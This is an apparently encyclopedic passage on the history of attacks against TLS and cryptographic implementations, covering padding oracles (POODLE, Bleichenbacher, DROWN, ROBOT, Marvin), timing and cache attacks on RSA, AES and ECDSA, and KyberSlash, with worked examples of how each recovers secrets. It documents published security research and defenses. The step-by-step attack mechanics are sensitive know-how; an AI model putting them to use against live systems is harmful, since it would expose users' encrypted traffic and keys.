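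But AlFardan and Paterson could combine their timing attack with the browser script from BEAST. If the script positions the cookie so that the attacker already knows one of the two bytes, the attacker has to guess only the other. Cookies often use only 64 different characters, so the attack needs 2^6 guesses with 2^7 measurements each, or 8,192 sessions per character. The attacker no longer has to insert text into an open connection, so the script doesn't have to get around the browser's rules. AlFardan and Paterson tested the timing attack in their laboratory, but they only estimated the figure for cookies.

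Their attack was easier against DTLS, a variant of TLS for uses such as voice calls and games, because DTLS can keep a session open after an error. The attacker can also send many copies of a message in quick succession, so the tiny delays add up. AlFardan and Paterson called this attack fully practical, but the cryptographer Matthew Green, in *Attack of the week* (2013), judged it "borderline practical" against DTLS and more theoretical against ordinary TLS. Another team had independently found essentially the same leak but dismissed it as "too small to be measured over the network".

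On their website, AlFardan and Paterson agreed that the attacks posed no significant danger to ordinary users in their current form. In 2011, Paterson had helped prove that the way TLS used CBC was secure, provided the receiver did not reveal why decryption had failed. The proof still held after Lucky Thirteen, but none of the software he and AlFardan examined fully met that condition.

Adding random delays does little, because an attacker can average them out. Programmers had to make the server do the same amount of work whatever the padding, which Paterson called "a bit of a nightmare". In 2016 Juraj Somorovsky found that OpenSSL's fix for Lucky Thirteen had created a new padding oracle on processors with built-in AES instructions.

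### POODLE

SSL 3.0, from 1996, had a worse problem. It specified only the last byte of the padding, which gave the padding's length, and allowed the other bytes to have any value. If the padding fills a whole 16-byte block, the server checks only that the last byte is 15.

Möller, Duong and Kotowicz (2014), in *This POODLE Bites*, turned this into an attack on cookies. A script makes the browser send a request in which the last block is all padding and an earlier block ends with the next unknown byte of the cookie. The attacker intercepts the request and replaces the padding block with a copy of that earlier block. If the last byte of the copy decrypts to 15, the server removes the block as padding, finds a correct MAC, and accepts the request. Otherwise, the server almost certainly rejects the request.

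Each attempt has a 1 in 256 chance of success. If it succeeds, the attacker learns the last byte of D(copied block), as in Vaudenay's attack, and uses it to calculate the cookie byte. If it fails, the browser opens a new connection with a new key, and the attacker tries again with the same odds. Each byte therefore takes 256 requests on average, with no upper limit, and a 16-character cookie takes about 4,096. To move the next cookie byte to the end of the block, the attacker shortens the address in the request by one byte and lengthens the body by one. The attack requires no timing measurements, because the attacker can see whether the server accepted the request.

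By 2014 almost all browsers and servers supported TLS and normally used it. But some faulty servers failed when a browser offered a newer version of the protocol, so browsers retried with older ones, down to SSL 3.0. An attacker who controlled the network could interfere with each attempt until the browser fell back to SSL 3.0.

In a message to the TLS mailing list in November 2003, eleven years before POODLE, Möller described how an attacker could replace the padding block. OpenSSL's 2004 page listed this as a flaw intrinsic to SSL 3.0, but added that an attacker could not easily force two computers to use SSL 3.0 if both supported TLS 1.0. That was true of the protocol itself, which protects the choice of version, but browsers bypassed this protection by retrying failed connections with older versions.

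Möller and his colleagues recommended turning SSL 3.0 off because they saw no reasonable way to repair it, as its only alternative to CBC encryption was RC4. For anyone who still needed it, they proposed that browsers mark every retry at an older version with a special value. A server that supports a newer version can then tell that something has interfered with the connection and refuse it. In December 2014 it turned out that some TLS servers also failed to check all the padding bytes, so attackers could use POODLE against them without forcing a downgrade. OpenSSL's page had mentioned reports of such software ten years earlier.

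### Authenticating first

In his 2002 paper, Vaudenay proposed that the sender add the padding before authenticating the message, so that the receiver can reject any altered message before looking at its padding. He had at first thought that authentication was more than the problem required, but changed his mind when David Wagner found an attack on a simpler fix, which added an unkeyed hash to the message. Canvel and colleagues also recommended padding first for future versions of TLS, but Paterson said in 2013 that such a redesign had been too invasive.

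TLS instead gained authenticated encryption, in which a single algorithm encrypts the message and protects it against changes. The most common choice, AES-GCM, needs no padding. TLS 1.2 supported it from 2008, but in January 2013 only 11.4 percent of 200,000 surveyed websites supported TLS 1.2. Browser makers and websites adopted it widely only after the attacks on CBC and RC4 left them with few alternatives. TLS 1.3, published in 2018, removed CBC and RC4 and allows only authenticated encryption.

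## Bleichenbacher's 1998 attack on RSA padding and its returns

Daniel Bleichenbacher of Bell Laboratories found a padding oracle in the way SSL used RSA and described it in *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS #1* (1998), four years before Vaudenay's paper on CBC. The attack was practical from the start. The designers of TLS responded by hiding the error it relied on, but researchers kept finding new ways to detect that error over the next 25 years.

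### RSA and its padding

An RSA public key consists of n, the product of the two primes, and a number e. The private key is another number, d. With m for the message, written as a number smaller than n, and "mod n" for the remainder after dividing by n:

ciphertext c = m^e mod n

message m = c^d mod n

Cryptographers call this textbook RSA, and it is unsafe on its own. The same message always gives the same ciphertext, so an eavesdropper can encrypt guesses with the public key and compare. Software therefore adds random padding before it encrypts. In PKCS #1 v1.5, a format that RSA Data Security published in 1993, the padded message is as long as n and looks like this:

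00 02 | at least eight random bytes, none of them 00 | 00 | message

The recipient decrypts the block, checks that it starts with 00 02, looks for the next 00 byte, and takes everything after it as the message.

In SSL 3.0, the client chose a random secret as the message, and both sides derived the connection's keys from it. If the padding was wrong, the server sent an error and closed the connection. Otherwise it continued the handshake, the exchange that sets up the connection. An attacker who didn't know the secret could not complete the handshake, but had already learned from the server's response whether the padding was right.

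### From yes-or-no answers to the message

Suppose an attacker has intercepted the ciphertext c and wants the message m. The attacker picks a number s and sends the server c · s^e mod n. Since c is m^e mod n, this equals (m·s)^e mod n, which the server decrypts to m·s mod n. The attacker can therefore multiply the message by any number without knowing it. The product usually has invalid padding, but occasionally the padding is valid by chance.

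Let B = 2^(8(k−2)), where k is the length of n in bytes. A block that starts with 00 02 is at least 2B and less than 3B when read as a number. After each accepted query, the attacker knows that

2B ≤ m·s mod n < 3B.

A small example with decimal digits shows how this reveals m. Let n = 89 × 97 = 8633 and e = 5, and let a four-digit number count as correctly padded if it starts with 02. B is then 100, and the valid numbers run from 200 to 299. The attacker has intercepted the ciphertext 4534. The message is 247, but the attacker knows only that it is between 200 and 299.

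The attacker tries values of s in order, starting at 29, because with a smaller s the product sm is always too large to be valid and too small to exceed n. The server rejects seven values and accepts s = 36, for which the attacker sends 4534 × 36^5 mod 8633 = 1942. So 36m, minus some multiple of 8633, is between 200 and 299. Since m is also between 200 and 299, 36m is between 7200 and 10764, and the only multiple that fits is 8633. Therefore 36m is between 8833 and 8932, and m must be 246, 247 or 248.

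Next the attacker picks an s that separates the three candidates. Multiplying them by s = 106 gives 177, 283 and 389 modulo 8633, and only 283 is valid. The server accepts, so m is 247. The attack took nine queries.

With a real key, several multiples of n usually fit after the first success, so the attacker has several possible ranges for m. A second success almost always reduces them to one. From then on the attacker can choose each s so that a success cuts the range roughly in half, until only one number is left.

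The two early successes take nearly all of the queries. A random block starts with 00 02 about once in 65,536 times. A strict server also requires eight nonzero bytes followed by a 00 somewhere, and Bleichenbacher put the chance of that at 0.18 or more for keys of at least 512 bits. At 0.18, about one query in 364,000 succeeds. His estimate allows for three such searches, or 1.09 million queries, though the third is needed only if the attacker starts from a number that isn't correctly padded. For a 1,024-bit key, the attacker must then halve the range 1,024 times, which adds only about 11,000 queries because each halving takes about eleven. The total is close to 2^20, and people came to call this the million message attack. In his tests, on an oracle he had written himself, it took between 300,000 and 2 million queries.

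The attacker can also use the server to sign messages without learning the private key. Signing in RSA means applying the private key to a padded hash, so the attacker submits the padded hash as if it were an intercepted ciphertext. This is the case that requires the third search.

Bleichenbacher remarked that people often considered a weakness to chosen ciphertexts "only a theoretical weakness", because under the usual definition the attacker gets a full decryption of any ciphertext submitted. His attack needed only one bit of information per query. Hal Finney, a programmer, tested three SSL servers for him and found that two leaked enough information for the attack.

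### Hiding the error

Bleichenbacher recommended checking a message's integrity immediately after decrypting it, and using a better format. Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway had already proposed one, OAEP, in 1994. It makes it infeasible to produce a valid ciphertext without knowing the message, and version 2 of PKCS #1 included it in 1998.

TLS 1.0, published in 1999, kept the old padding format for compatibility but instructed servers to replace a badly padded secret with a random one and continue the handshake. The client has to prove at the end of the handshake that it knows the secret, so an attacker fails at that point whether the padding was right or wrong, and should see the same error in both cases.

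This works only if the server behaves identically in both cases, including in how long it takes. The first problem came from a two-byte version number at the start of the secret. Bleichenbacher had suggested that servers always check it and answer a mismatch with the same error as bad padding, but TLS 1.0 did not clearly specify how to handle one. In 2003 Vlastimil Klíma, Ondrej Pokorný and Tomáš Rosa showed that a server's reaction to a wrong version number could serve as the oracle, since a server checks the version number only if the padding is valid. They reported that two thirds of the servers they tested were vulnerable.

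Timing was also a problem, because a server that generated the random secret only after finding bad padding took slightly longer in that case. TLS 1.1 tried to deal with both problems. TLS 1.2 offered two procedures, each with variations for old software, and recommended one of them.

In 2012 Romain Bardou and colleagues applied the attack to smart cards and other security tokens, which can import an encrypted key and return an error if its padding is wrong. They also made the attack need far fewer queries, partly by multiplying the message by fractions such as 7/8. Any number can be divided by 8 modulo n, but the result is an ordinary eighth of the message only if the message is a multiple of 8. In that case, seven times the result is close to the original message, so it often still starts with 00 02. If the device accepts it, the attacker has narrowed the range of possible messages before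 the long search for s begins.

The improved attack took about 10,000 queries on average against the devices that leaked the most information and about 18 million against the strictest. A device that rejects many blocks starting with 00 02, for example because the message inside has the wrong length, gives the attacker fewer useful responses. For a 1,024-bit key, as few as 3,800 queries could be enough.

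### DROWN

In *DROWN*, Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues (2016) turned the countermeasure into an oracle by using SSL 2.0, a 1995 protocol with well-known flaws. To comply with American export rules, the protocol had an option in which RSA protected only 5 of a key's 16 bytes and the client sent the other 11 unencrypted. The server replied with a message encrypted under that key before the client had proved that it had the key.

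The attacker sends a ciphertext, tries the 2^40 possible values of the five bytes until one matches the server's reply, and then sends the same ciphertext again. If the padding is valid, the server decrypts the same five bytes, so the value already found matches the second reply too. If the padding is invalid, the server follows the countermeasure and generates new random bytes, so that value no longer matches.

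The attack worked even if the victim's browser never used SSL 2.0, as long as some server accepted SSL 2.0 with the same RSA key that protected the browser's TLS connections. The attacker recorded ordinary TLS connections and used that server to decrypt their secrets. These secrets were 48 bytes long and the SSL 2.0 server accepted only five, so the attacker used fractions like Bardou's to turn a secret into a message of the right form. This worked for about one connection in 1,000, which is enough to steal a password that a browser sends with every connection.

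For a 2,048-bit key, the attack needed about 1,000 recorded connections, 40,000 connections to the server and 2^50 trial encryptions. Aviram and his colleagues ran it on rented Amazon machines in under eight hours for $440. OpenSSL also had a bug that sped up the attack, from at least 1998 until March 2015, when its developers removed it without noticing while fixing something else. Against servers that still had the bug, the attack took less than a minute on one processor core, fast enough to intercept a connection while the browser waited.

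The team scanned the Internet and found that 17 percent of web servers with encryption accepted SSL 2.0, but 33 percent were vulnerable, because many shared a key with another server that accepted it, often an email server. David Wagner and Bruce Schneier had written in 1996 that their attacks on SSL 2.0 would become irrelevant once servers stopped accepting it. Twenty years later, six million web servers still accepted it. In their conference slides, Aviram and colleagues said that before DROWN, people commonly thought SSL 2.0 was better than no encryption and that leaving it on was fine, especially for email. But leaving it on also endangered connections that did not use SSL 2.0.

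### ROBOT

DROWN needed an obsolete protocol. In 2017 Hanno Böck, Juraj Somorovsky and Craig Young tested whether current TLS servers implemented the countermeasure correctly, and described the results in *Return Of Bleichenbacher's Oracle Threat (ROBOT)* (2018). They encrypted five messages, one correct and four with different mistakes, with each server's public key and compared the server's responses.

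Many servers always sent the same error message but behaved differently in some other way. Some closed the connection after one kind of mistake and waited after another. Some sent the error twice. Others showed a difference only if the researchers left out the last two messages of the handshake, because the server waited for them when the padding was valid and closed the connection when it wasn't.

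Of the 100 most popular domains, 27 were vulnerable, including Facebook and PayPal, compared with 2.8 percent of the top million. Most sites used OpenSSL, which implemented the countermeasure correctly. Large sites more often used traffic-distribution devices from F5, and several of its products did not implement it correctly. The team used Bleichenbacher's original algorithm, which needed fewer than a million queries on average where the server accepted most blocks starting with 00 02, and several million elsewhere. To demonstrate the attack, they signed the message "We hacked Facebook with a Bleichenbacher Oracle" with Facebook's private key.

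Facebook's bug was in its own modification of OpenSSL. The company fixed it within a week, but the researchers could still tell the errors apart by leaving out the last messages, and Facebook had to fix it again. Cisco declined to fix a discontinued product that supported no other way of agreeing on a key, and Cisco's own website behaved exactly like that product.

Böck and his colleagues were surprised by how little they had to invent. DROWN and several other papers had already warned about this family of attacks, but the affected vendors had not tested their products, and most popular testing tools didn't check for these attacks.

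### Thirty seconds and five servers

By 2018 most connections had replaced RSA encryption with Diffie-Hellman key exchange, in which both sides contribute to a shared key and the server uses RSA only to sign. An attacker can interfere with the handshake so that the browser falls back to sending a secret encrypted with RSA, but the attacker then has to decrypt it before the browser gives up, usually after 30 seconds. Bleichenbacher's attack is hard to speed up with more machines, because each query depends on the answers to earlier ones.

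In *The 9 Lives of Bleichenbacher's CAT* (2018), Ronen, Gillham and colleagues showed how to split the attack among several servers that share a certificate. With five servers, an attacker could recover a full 2,048-bit block in under 30 seconds. Their oracle was the processor's cache, a small fast memory whose state reveals which code or data a program has just used. They broke seven of the nine fully patched TLS libraries they tested, including OpenSSL. The attack failed against BearSSL and Google's BoringSSL.

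The attacker has to run a program on the same machine as the server. This rules out most outsiders, but The Register's *Warning* (2018) pointed out that malware or rogue users could still do it. One of the researchers was Adi Shamir, the S in RSA. His co-author David Wong wrote in a blog post about the paper that "the inventor of RSA himself" was now recommending that people drop RSA from TLS, meaning RSA encryption.

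### Marvin

The ROBOT team had not tested for timing leaks. Böck, Somorovsky and Young wrote on their website, *The ROBOT Attack*, that timing variants of the attack "tend to be very hard to exploit in practice". In their paper, they mentioned one timing leak that Adam Langley had told them about. OpenSSL stored large numbers without their leading zeros, so it handled a decrypted block slightly faster if the block started with several zeros. They wrote that it was unclear whether anyone could exploit so small a difference.

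Hubert Kario of Red Hat reported measurements of this leak and others in *Everlasting ROBOT* (2023). He named the attack Marvin, after the android in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* who lasts until the end of the universe, because he didn't expect it to go away. The timing difference in OpenSSL was just under 30 nanoseconds. In GnuTLS, another library, the leak came from code that decided whether to print a debugging message.

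Earlier researchers had missed such differences partly because the usual statistical tests assume that each measurement is independent of the others. But a computer's response times drift, so neighboring measurements resemble each other. Kario sent the different kinds of ciphertext in random order and compared measurements taken close together, which largely cancels the drift. According to Red Hat's *The Marvin Attack*, this method can detect differences of a few processor cycles across a network several kilometers long. A smaller leak takes more measurements, but Red Hat says it can't be dismissed as too small to detect.

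Kario carried out the whole attack against two Python libraries that use OpenSSL, with 1,024-bit keys. It took about 163,000 queries, or nine hours on a laptop for one library and just under four hours on a desktop for the other. He didn't do the same against a TLS server. Red Hat estimates that an attacker connected to the same network switch would need a few days against a vulnerable version of OpenSSL, and a couple of hours against NSS, the library in Firefox. Red Hat had no reason to believe anyone had used the attack before Kario published it.

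The repairs were difficult too. Mozilla's first fix for NSS cut the leak from about 5 microseconds to 60 nanoseconds but didn't remove it. The developers of both Python libraries released fixes that failed because the libraries still handled an error differently from a success.

Kario's remedy is for the library to return no error when the padding is wrong. Instead, it computes a random-looking message from the private key and the ciphertext and returns it as if it were genuine. Sending a ciphertext twice, which exposed valid padding in DROWN, reveals nothing here because the same ciphertext always gives the same message. OpenSSL's developers adopted this for version 3.2. Kario still called it a last resort and advised libraries to stop supporting the padding format for encryption.

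### Workarounds and replacements

Böck and colleagues concluded that it is "a bad strategy to counter cryptographic attacks with workarounds", and that TLS should have abandoned the RSA padding format in 1998. They pointed out that TLS's designers had also kept CBC and relied on workarounds, with the same result. Aviram and colleagues blamed the habit of giving up compatibility only when an attack is practical, since an early sign of weakness in cryptography can mean trouble later. That criticism fits SSL 2.0's weak export ciphers better than it fits the RSA format, because the attack on the format was practical from the start. TLS's designers took that attack seriously, but they overestimated how reliably hundreds of programmers could hide padding errors.

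They had reasons to keep the format. Switching would have cut off older software, and patent concerns delayed the main alternative, elliptic-curve Diffie-Hellman. Moving to OAEP would not have ended the problem. In 2001 James Manger showed that if software reveals whether the first byte of an OAEP block is zero, an attacker needs only about one query per bit of the key to decrypt a message, or roughly 1,000 for a 1,024-bit key. The leaks Kario found in the number-handling code of OpenSSL and NSS also affect OAEP.

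TLS removed the weakness only in version 1.3, by dropping RSA encryption altogether. Even a server running 1.3 is at some risk if it shares its key with a vulnerable older server, because an attacker might use the older one to forge a signature. By the time of ROBOT, websites could turn off RSA encryption with little disruption. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many of them, told the team that only about 1 percent of its connections still used it. Turning it off for email was harder because the mail app on some old Android phones still depended on it.

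The format remains in use outside TLS. S/MIME, a standard for encrypted email, now supports OAEP but still allows the old padding. So do JSON Web Tokens, which websites use to pass on login data, although they date from long after 1998. Red Hat's list of software affected by Marvin has grown to dozens of entries, including a flaw in Java fixed in April 2025 and one in Ruby from the same year. Most of the affected applications that use OpenSSL have received only workarounds, and Red Hat warns that they may still be vulnerable when they rely on smart cards or similar hardware, the kind of device Bardou and his colleagues attacked in 2012.

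## Timing attacks: from Kocher's 1996 paper to keys recovered over a network

Lucky Thirteen and Marvin used response times to detect a padding error that the server was supposed to hide. An older kind of timing attack recovers the private key itself. Kocher (1995) released an early draft describing this attack in *Announce*, a post to the Cypherpunks list, to alert people as quickly as possible. The finished paper, *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems*, followed in 1996. In it, Kocher wrote that intuition had suggested timing would reveal only a little, such as how many 1 bits a key contains.

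### One bit at a time

To decrypt an RSA ciphertext y, a computer raises it to the power of the private key x, modulo n. The simplest practical method is square-and-multiply. The computer starts with 1 and goes through the bits of x from the left. For each bit it squares the running result, and if the bit is 1 it also multiplies by y. If x is 13, which is 1101 in binary, the running result after each bit is y, y³, y⁶ and y¹³.

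Each 1 bit therefore requires an extra multiplication. The total time shows roughly how many 1 bits there are but not where they are. To locate them, Kocher used slight differences in multiplication time that depend on the numbers being multiplied.

Suppose the attacker knows several ciphertexts, how long the victim took to decrypt each, and the first few bits of the key. The attacker can repeat the victim's computation up to that point and work out how long the extra multiplication would take for each ciphertext if the next bit were 1. Subtracting that time from each total makes the remaining times more alike if the bit is 1, but adds unrelated variation if the bit is 0, because the victim never did the multiplication.

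Here is an example with four ciphertexts and invented times. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean.

| Ciphertext | Extra multiplication | Total if the bit is 1 | After subtracting | Total if the bit is 0 | After subtracting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 105 | 91 | 103 | 89 |
| B | 10 | 99 | 89 | 99 | 89 |
| C | 14 | 103 | 89 | 101 | 87 |
| D | 10 | 101 | 91 | 105 | 95 |
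| Variance | 4 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 9 |

The total times have a variance of 5 whether the bit is 1 or 0, but subtracting the predicted times lowers the variance to 1 if the bit is 1 and raises it to 9 if the bit is 0. The attacker then moves on to the next bit with the same measurements. After a wrong guess, all later predictions are wrong too, so the variance stops falling and the attacker knows to go back.

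Kocher tested this step on a 120-MHz Pentium with RSAREF, a toolkit from RSA Laboratories. A full exponentiation took about 0.42 seconds, with a standard deviation of only 235 microseconds. With 250 timings, the test picked the right guess over a wrong one 88 percent of the time, slightly more often than he had predicted. His measurements were accurate and made on his own computer, and he warned that noisier ones would require more samples.

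The attack also required the victim to reuse the key and the attacker to know the modulus. Most RSA software computes separately modulo the two primes, p and q, which is up to four times faster. The attacker can't repeat this computation because the primes are secret. Kocher suggested sending such software numbers close to a guess at p, because RSAREF took an average of 74 microseconds to reduce a number above p and 42 to reduce one below it. He called his attacks on this kind of RSA "currently theoretical".

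### A web server half a mile away

For the next seven years, researchers applied timing attacks only to smart cards and similar devices. According to *Remote Timing Attacks are Practical* (Brumley and Boneh, 2003), people generally believed that web servers were safe because they run many programs at once, which would hide small timing differences, and because their RSA software used a faster method that defeated Kocher's original attack. Brumley and Boneh tested both assumptions on OpenSSL.

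They searched for q, the smaller prime, one bit at a time. OpenSSL's method of multiplying modulo q sometimes ends with an extra subtraction. For a ciphertext g, the chance of this at each multiplication is

(g mod q) / 2R,

where R is a fixed power of two. The chance rises as g approaches q from below and drops sharply just above it, so the decryption time changes abruptly at q.

Suppose q is 10110101 in binary and the attacker knows that it starts with 101. The attacker times the decryption of 10100000 and 10110000. Both are below q, so the times are similar, and the attacker infers that the next bit is 1. The attacker then compares 10110000 with 10111000. q lies between them, so the times differ clearly, and the attacker infers that the next bit is 0.

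A second effect worked against the first. OpenSSL multiplied numbers of equal length with a fast routine and other numbers with a slower one, which made numbers just above q slower to decrypt. Which effect was stronger depended on the stage of the attack, so Brumley and Boneh looked at the size of the timing difference and ignored its direction.

OpenSSL rarely multiplied by the guess, g, so timing a single guess gave a weak signal. Brumley and Boneh strengthened it by adding up the times for 400 neighboring values of each guess and measuring each value seven times. They needed only the top 256 bits of the 512-bit prime, since a known algorithm finds the rest. With two guesses per bit, the attack took 2 × 400 × 7 × 256 = 1,433,600 queries and about two hours.

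"Remote Timing Attacks Are Practical" (Brumley and Boneh, 2003) describes recovering the private key of an Apache web server in another building, about half a mile away and behind three routers. The TLS countermeasure against Bleichenbacher's attack did not protect the server, because the timing attack only required measuring how long the server's error message took to arrive.

The attack still needed a quiet network. Brumley and Boneh judged networks with less than a millisecond of timing variation to be vulnerable, a condition much more likely on a campus network than over a long-distance connection. But developers could not easily rule out the attack by testing. When Brumley and Boneh added six do-nothing instructions to their test program, the timing difference for one bit of q changed direction.

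### Blinding and constant-time code

Kocher had already described a good defense, called blinding. Before decrypting a ciphertext c, the server picks a random number r and computes c · r^e mod n. Decrypting this gives m · r, and the server divides by r to get the message m. Bleichenbacher's attack relies on the same property of RSA, which the server uses here to hide what it is decrypting. The attacker doesn't know r, so the decryption times no longer correspond to any number they know or chose. The server needs a new r each time, or the attacker could eventually learn it from the timing too.

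Blinding slows decryption by 2 to 10 percent. Mozilla's NSS library already used it in 2003. OpenSSL offered it as an option, but the module that connected OpenSSL to Apache didn't turn it on. After Brumley and Boneh's attack, OpenSSL made blinding the default, seven years after Kocher published it.

Adding random delays is much less effective, because the number of measurements an attacker needs grows only with the square of the noise. In Kocher's example, 1,000 timings are enough when the times have a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds. Adding random delays with a standard deviation of one second raises the number needed to 10 million, but each decryption then takes several seconds.

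The other defense is constant-time code, whose running time does not depend on any secret. Such code can't use a secret to choose which instructions to run or which memory address to read, and it can't pass a secret to an instruction whose speed depends on its inputs. Kocher warned that this was hard because memory caches, the processor's instructions and the compiler (which translates source code into instructions) can all make running times vary. Doing the extra multiplication for every bit and discarding unneeded results is not enough, since the times of later squarings still depend on the key. Brumley and Boneh added that a compiler might remove a dummy operation because the program never uses its result.

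Blinding depends on the algebra of RSA and doesn't carry over directly to a cipher like AES, so AES software needed constant-time code.

### How a cache reveals which memory a program read

A processor can read its innermost cache in about 0.3 nanoseconds, while reading main memory can take 50 to 150. The cache stores recently used data in blocks, typically of 64 bytes. Each block can go into only one small part of the cache, called a set. When a program reads new data into a full set, the processor discards older data from that set, even if another program put it there. Programs can't read each other's data in the cache, but they can tell when some of their own has been discarded.

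Fast AES software looks up values in tables of 256 entries. In the first round, the position it reads is a byte of the message XORed with a byte of the key, so anyone who knows the message byte and the position can calculate the key byte.

*Efficient Cache Attacks on AES, and Countermeasures* (Tromer, Osvik and Shamir, 2009), a longer version of work first published in 2006, describes a method called Prime+Probe. The attacker runs an ordinary program on the same machine as the victim. The program fills the cache with its own data, triggers an encryption, and then times its reads of that data. A slow read means the encryption used the part of the cache that held the data.

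A 64-byte block holds 16 table entries, so the attacker learns only the first hexadecimal digit of the position. One encryption reads each table 36 times, which leaves any given block untouched only about one time in ten. The attacker therefore works by elimination. Suppose the message byte is 3c and the block with entries 80 to 8f is untouched. The position did not start with 8, so the key byte can't start with 3 XOR 8 = b. After enough encryptions, only one first digit remains possible for each key byte. The attacker then finds the remaining digits from the second-round lookups, which each depend on several key bytes.

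Tromer and his colleagues recovered a full AES key from OpenSSL on an Athlon 64 processor using 300 encryptions and 13 milliseconds of measurement. They also recovered the key of an encrypted Linux disk from 800 writes in 65 milliseconds, plus three seconds of analysis. They made both attacks easier by giving themselves the memory addresses involved, and without those the OpenSSL attack took 8,000 encryptions. They also set the disk to encrypt each block separately, and expected the attack to work less well with CBC, the recommended setting.

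A later method, Flush+Reload, lets the attacker observe a single block directly. According to lecture slides from TU Graz (2025), the attacker removes a block of a shared library from the cache, waits for the victim to encrypt, and reads the block again. A fast read means the victim loaded it. Flush+Reload requires memory that both programs share and an instruction for flushing the cache, which a script in a web page can't use.

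### "Not convinced"

Kocher mentioned tables and caches in 1996, and other researchers described cache attacks on paper in 1998 and 2002. Even so, according to Bernstein's *AES timing variability at a glance*, the designers of AES and the NIST officials who chose it wrongly claimed that table lookups were easy to do in constant time.

In November 2004 Bernstein reported in *Cache-timing attacks on AES* that he could recover some bits of an AES key by timing whole encryptions, without touching the cache. By April 2005 he had recovered the full key from a server he had written, which reported its own timing. On a cryptography mailing list that June, Hal Finney called this "pretty alarming". The security researcher Peter Gutmann objected that the server was "custom-written to act as an oracle for the attacker", as quoted in Finney's reply, *AES cache timing attack* (2005). Finney answered that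 the server's code encrypted random input and didn't seem to be such an oracle. Another subscriber in the thread was "not convinced about the practical significance of the attack" and saw no reason to give up table lookups.

The skeptics were largely right about Bernstein's attack. It required reference measurements from an identical machine with a known key, and when Tromer and his colleagues ran it against their encrypted disk for ten hours, it found nothing. But their own attack on the same disk took 65 milliseconds, so table lookups were still a poor choice. Pure timing attacks also improved. In *Cache-Collision Timing Attacks Against AES* (2006), Joseph Bonneau and Ilya Mironov recovered a full key from 2^13 timings under optimal conditions, nearly 10,000 times fewer than the best earlier attack of that type needed.

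Processor makers mostly solved the problem by adding instructions that perform AES without tables. According to *AES gets swizzled* (2026), the problem has returned on newer platforms such as WebAssembly, a format for running compiled programs in web browsers. WebAssembly doesn't give programs access to those instructions.

### Signatures from certified chips

Kocher's attack fails if the secret exponent changes every time, as it does in ECDSA, a common signature scheme based on elliptic curves. The signer picks a new secret number k, the nonce, for each signature. With private key d and message hash h, the signature consists of a number r derived from k and

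s = (h + d·r) / k mod n.

Anyone who learns one nonce can solve this equation for d, but a timing attacker usually learns much less. In many programs, the main calculation repeats a loop once for each bit of the nonce, skipping any zeros at the start, so a nonce that starts with zeros takes less time. One nonce in 256 starts with eight zeros, and its signature gives the attacker about eight bits of information on the 256-bit private key. By that count, 32 such signatures should be enough, and lattice techniques recover the key from only slightly more.

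In 2019 two teams found this leak in products that had security certificates. Jancar, Sedlacek and colleagues recovered the key of an Athena smart card from 2,100 signatures in about 30 minutes (*Minerva*), and found similar leaks in five software libraries. The chip's software had a secure signing function and a fast one. The card's makers used the fast one, although the chip's documentation said not to use it for secure data. One of the card's certificates was issued under the US standard FIPS 140-2, which did not require laboratories to test for side channels.

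*TPM-FAIL*, by Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues, examined Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs), which are meant to keep keys secret even from someone who controls the rest of the computer. It found timing leaks in Intel's version, which runs as software on a separate small processor, and in a chip from STMicroelectronics. The STMicroelectronics chip's certification covered timing attacks.

| Attacker | TPM | Signatures | Time |
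|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator of the computer | STMicroelectronics | 39,980 | 80 minutes |
| Administrator of the computer | Intel | 1,248 | 4 minutes |
| Ordinary user | Intel | 15,042 | 18 minutes |
| Client on the local network | Intel | 44,032 | about 5 hours |

In the last case, the client repeatedly connected to a virtual private network (VPN) server and timed its signatures. Moghimi and colleagues estimated the number of signatures from a larger recording. The attack worked over a network partly because the TPM was slow, taking about 200 milliseconds per signature, which made the timing differences large enough to detect despite some noise.

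The two computers were connected through a single switch. Jancar and colleagues do not consider such a setup "really remote", and when they discuss whether attackers can remotely exploit the leak they found themselves, their answer is "Maybe". They think more signatures might make up for a noisier connection. In their 2020 paper on *Minerva*, they used better mathematics to cut the number of signatures needed for one set of TPM-FAIL measurements from about 40,000 to 900.

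Intel issued a firmware update in November 2019, and STMicroelectronics produced a corrected chip. Owners of the smart cards probably can't fix them. The same kind of leak turned up in the GnuTLS library in 2024.

### When constant-time code takes varying time

Constant-time code normally aims to use the same number of processor cycles whatever the secret is. But many processors adjust their clock speed, and so the length of each cycle, according to their power use, which depends on the data. An attacker can therefore learn something about power use by measuring only time. In 2022, "Hertzbleed" used this to recover keys from constant-time implementations of SIKE, an encryption scheme designed to resist quantum computers.

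The compiler caused the problem in Kyber, another such scheme, which NIST has standardized as ML-KEM. To turn each decrypted number t into one bit of the message, the official reference code computed

(2t + 1664) / 3329,

rounded down, and kept the last bit. The number t is secret, and division instructions take longer for some numbers than for others. Programmers could expect a compiler to replace division by a fixed number with multiplication, which is faster and usually takes constant time. A programmer who looked at the compiled program could easily have confirmed this. But with a common setting that makes programs smaller, the widely used compiler gcc kept the division.

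RustSec's advisory *KyberSlash* (December 2023) warned that the flaw affected various Kyber libraries. Bernstein, Bhargavan and colleagues describe the full attacks in their paper *KyberSlash* (2025). They sent specially made ciphertexts whose decryption time depended on a small part of the key. On a Raspberry Pi 2, a small hobby computer, they recovered the key in two to four hours, using about 1.8 million decryptions. A second division in the same code let them recover a key from a Cortex-M4, a chip for small devices, within four minutes. Each attack succeeded in all ten trials.

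The conditions favored the attackers. On the Raspberry Pi, their program ran on the same processor as the victim's. In the four-minute attack, the Cortex-M4 timed its own decryptions, though the attack also worked when the computer sending the ciphertexts over a serial cable did the timing. KyberSlash also requires the victim to use the same key many times. Wiz's *GHSA-9763-4f94-gfch*, a copy of the advisory for one affected library, notes that typical TLS connections are safe because they use each key only once.

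Developers of various libraries quickly fixed the code. Bernstein and colleagues also modified Valgrind, a tool that watches programs as they run, to report when a secret reaches a variable-time instruction. They tested more than 1,000 implementations of cryptographic algorithms and found several other potential leaks. They point out that Kocher's 1996 paper had already listed division instructions and compiler optimizations among the causes of timing variation.

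## Rowhammer: a memory reliability fault that became a way to take over machines

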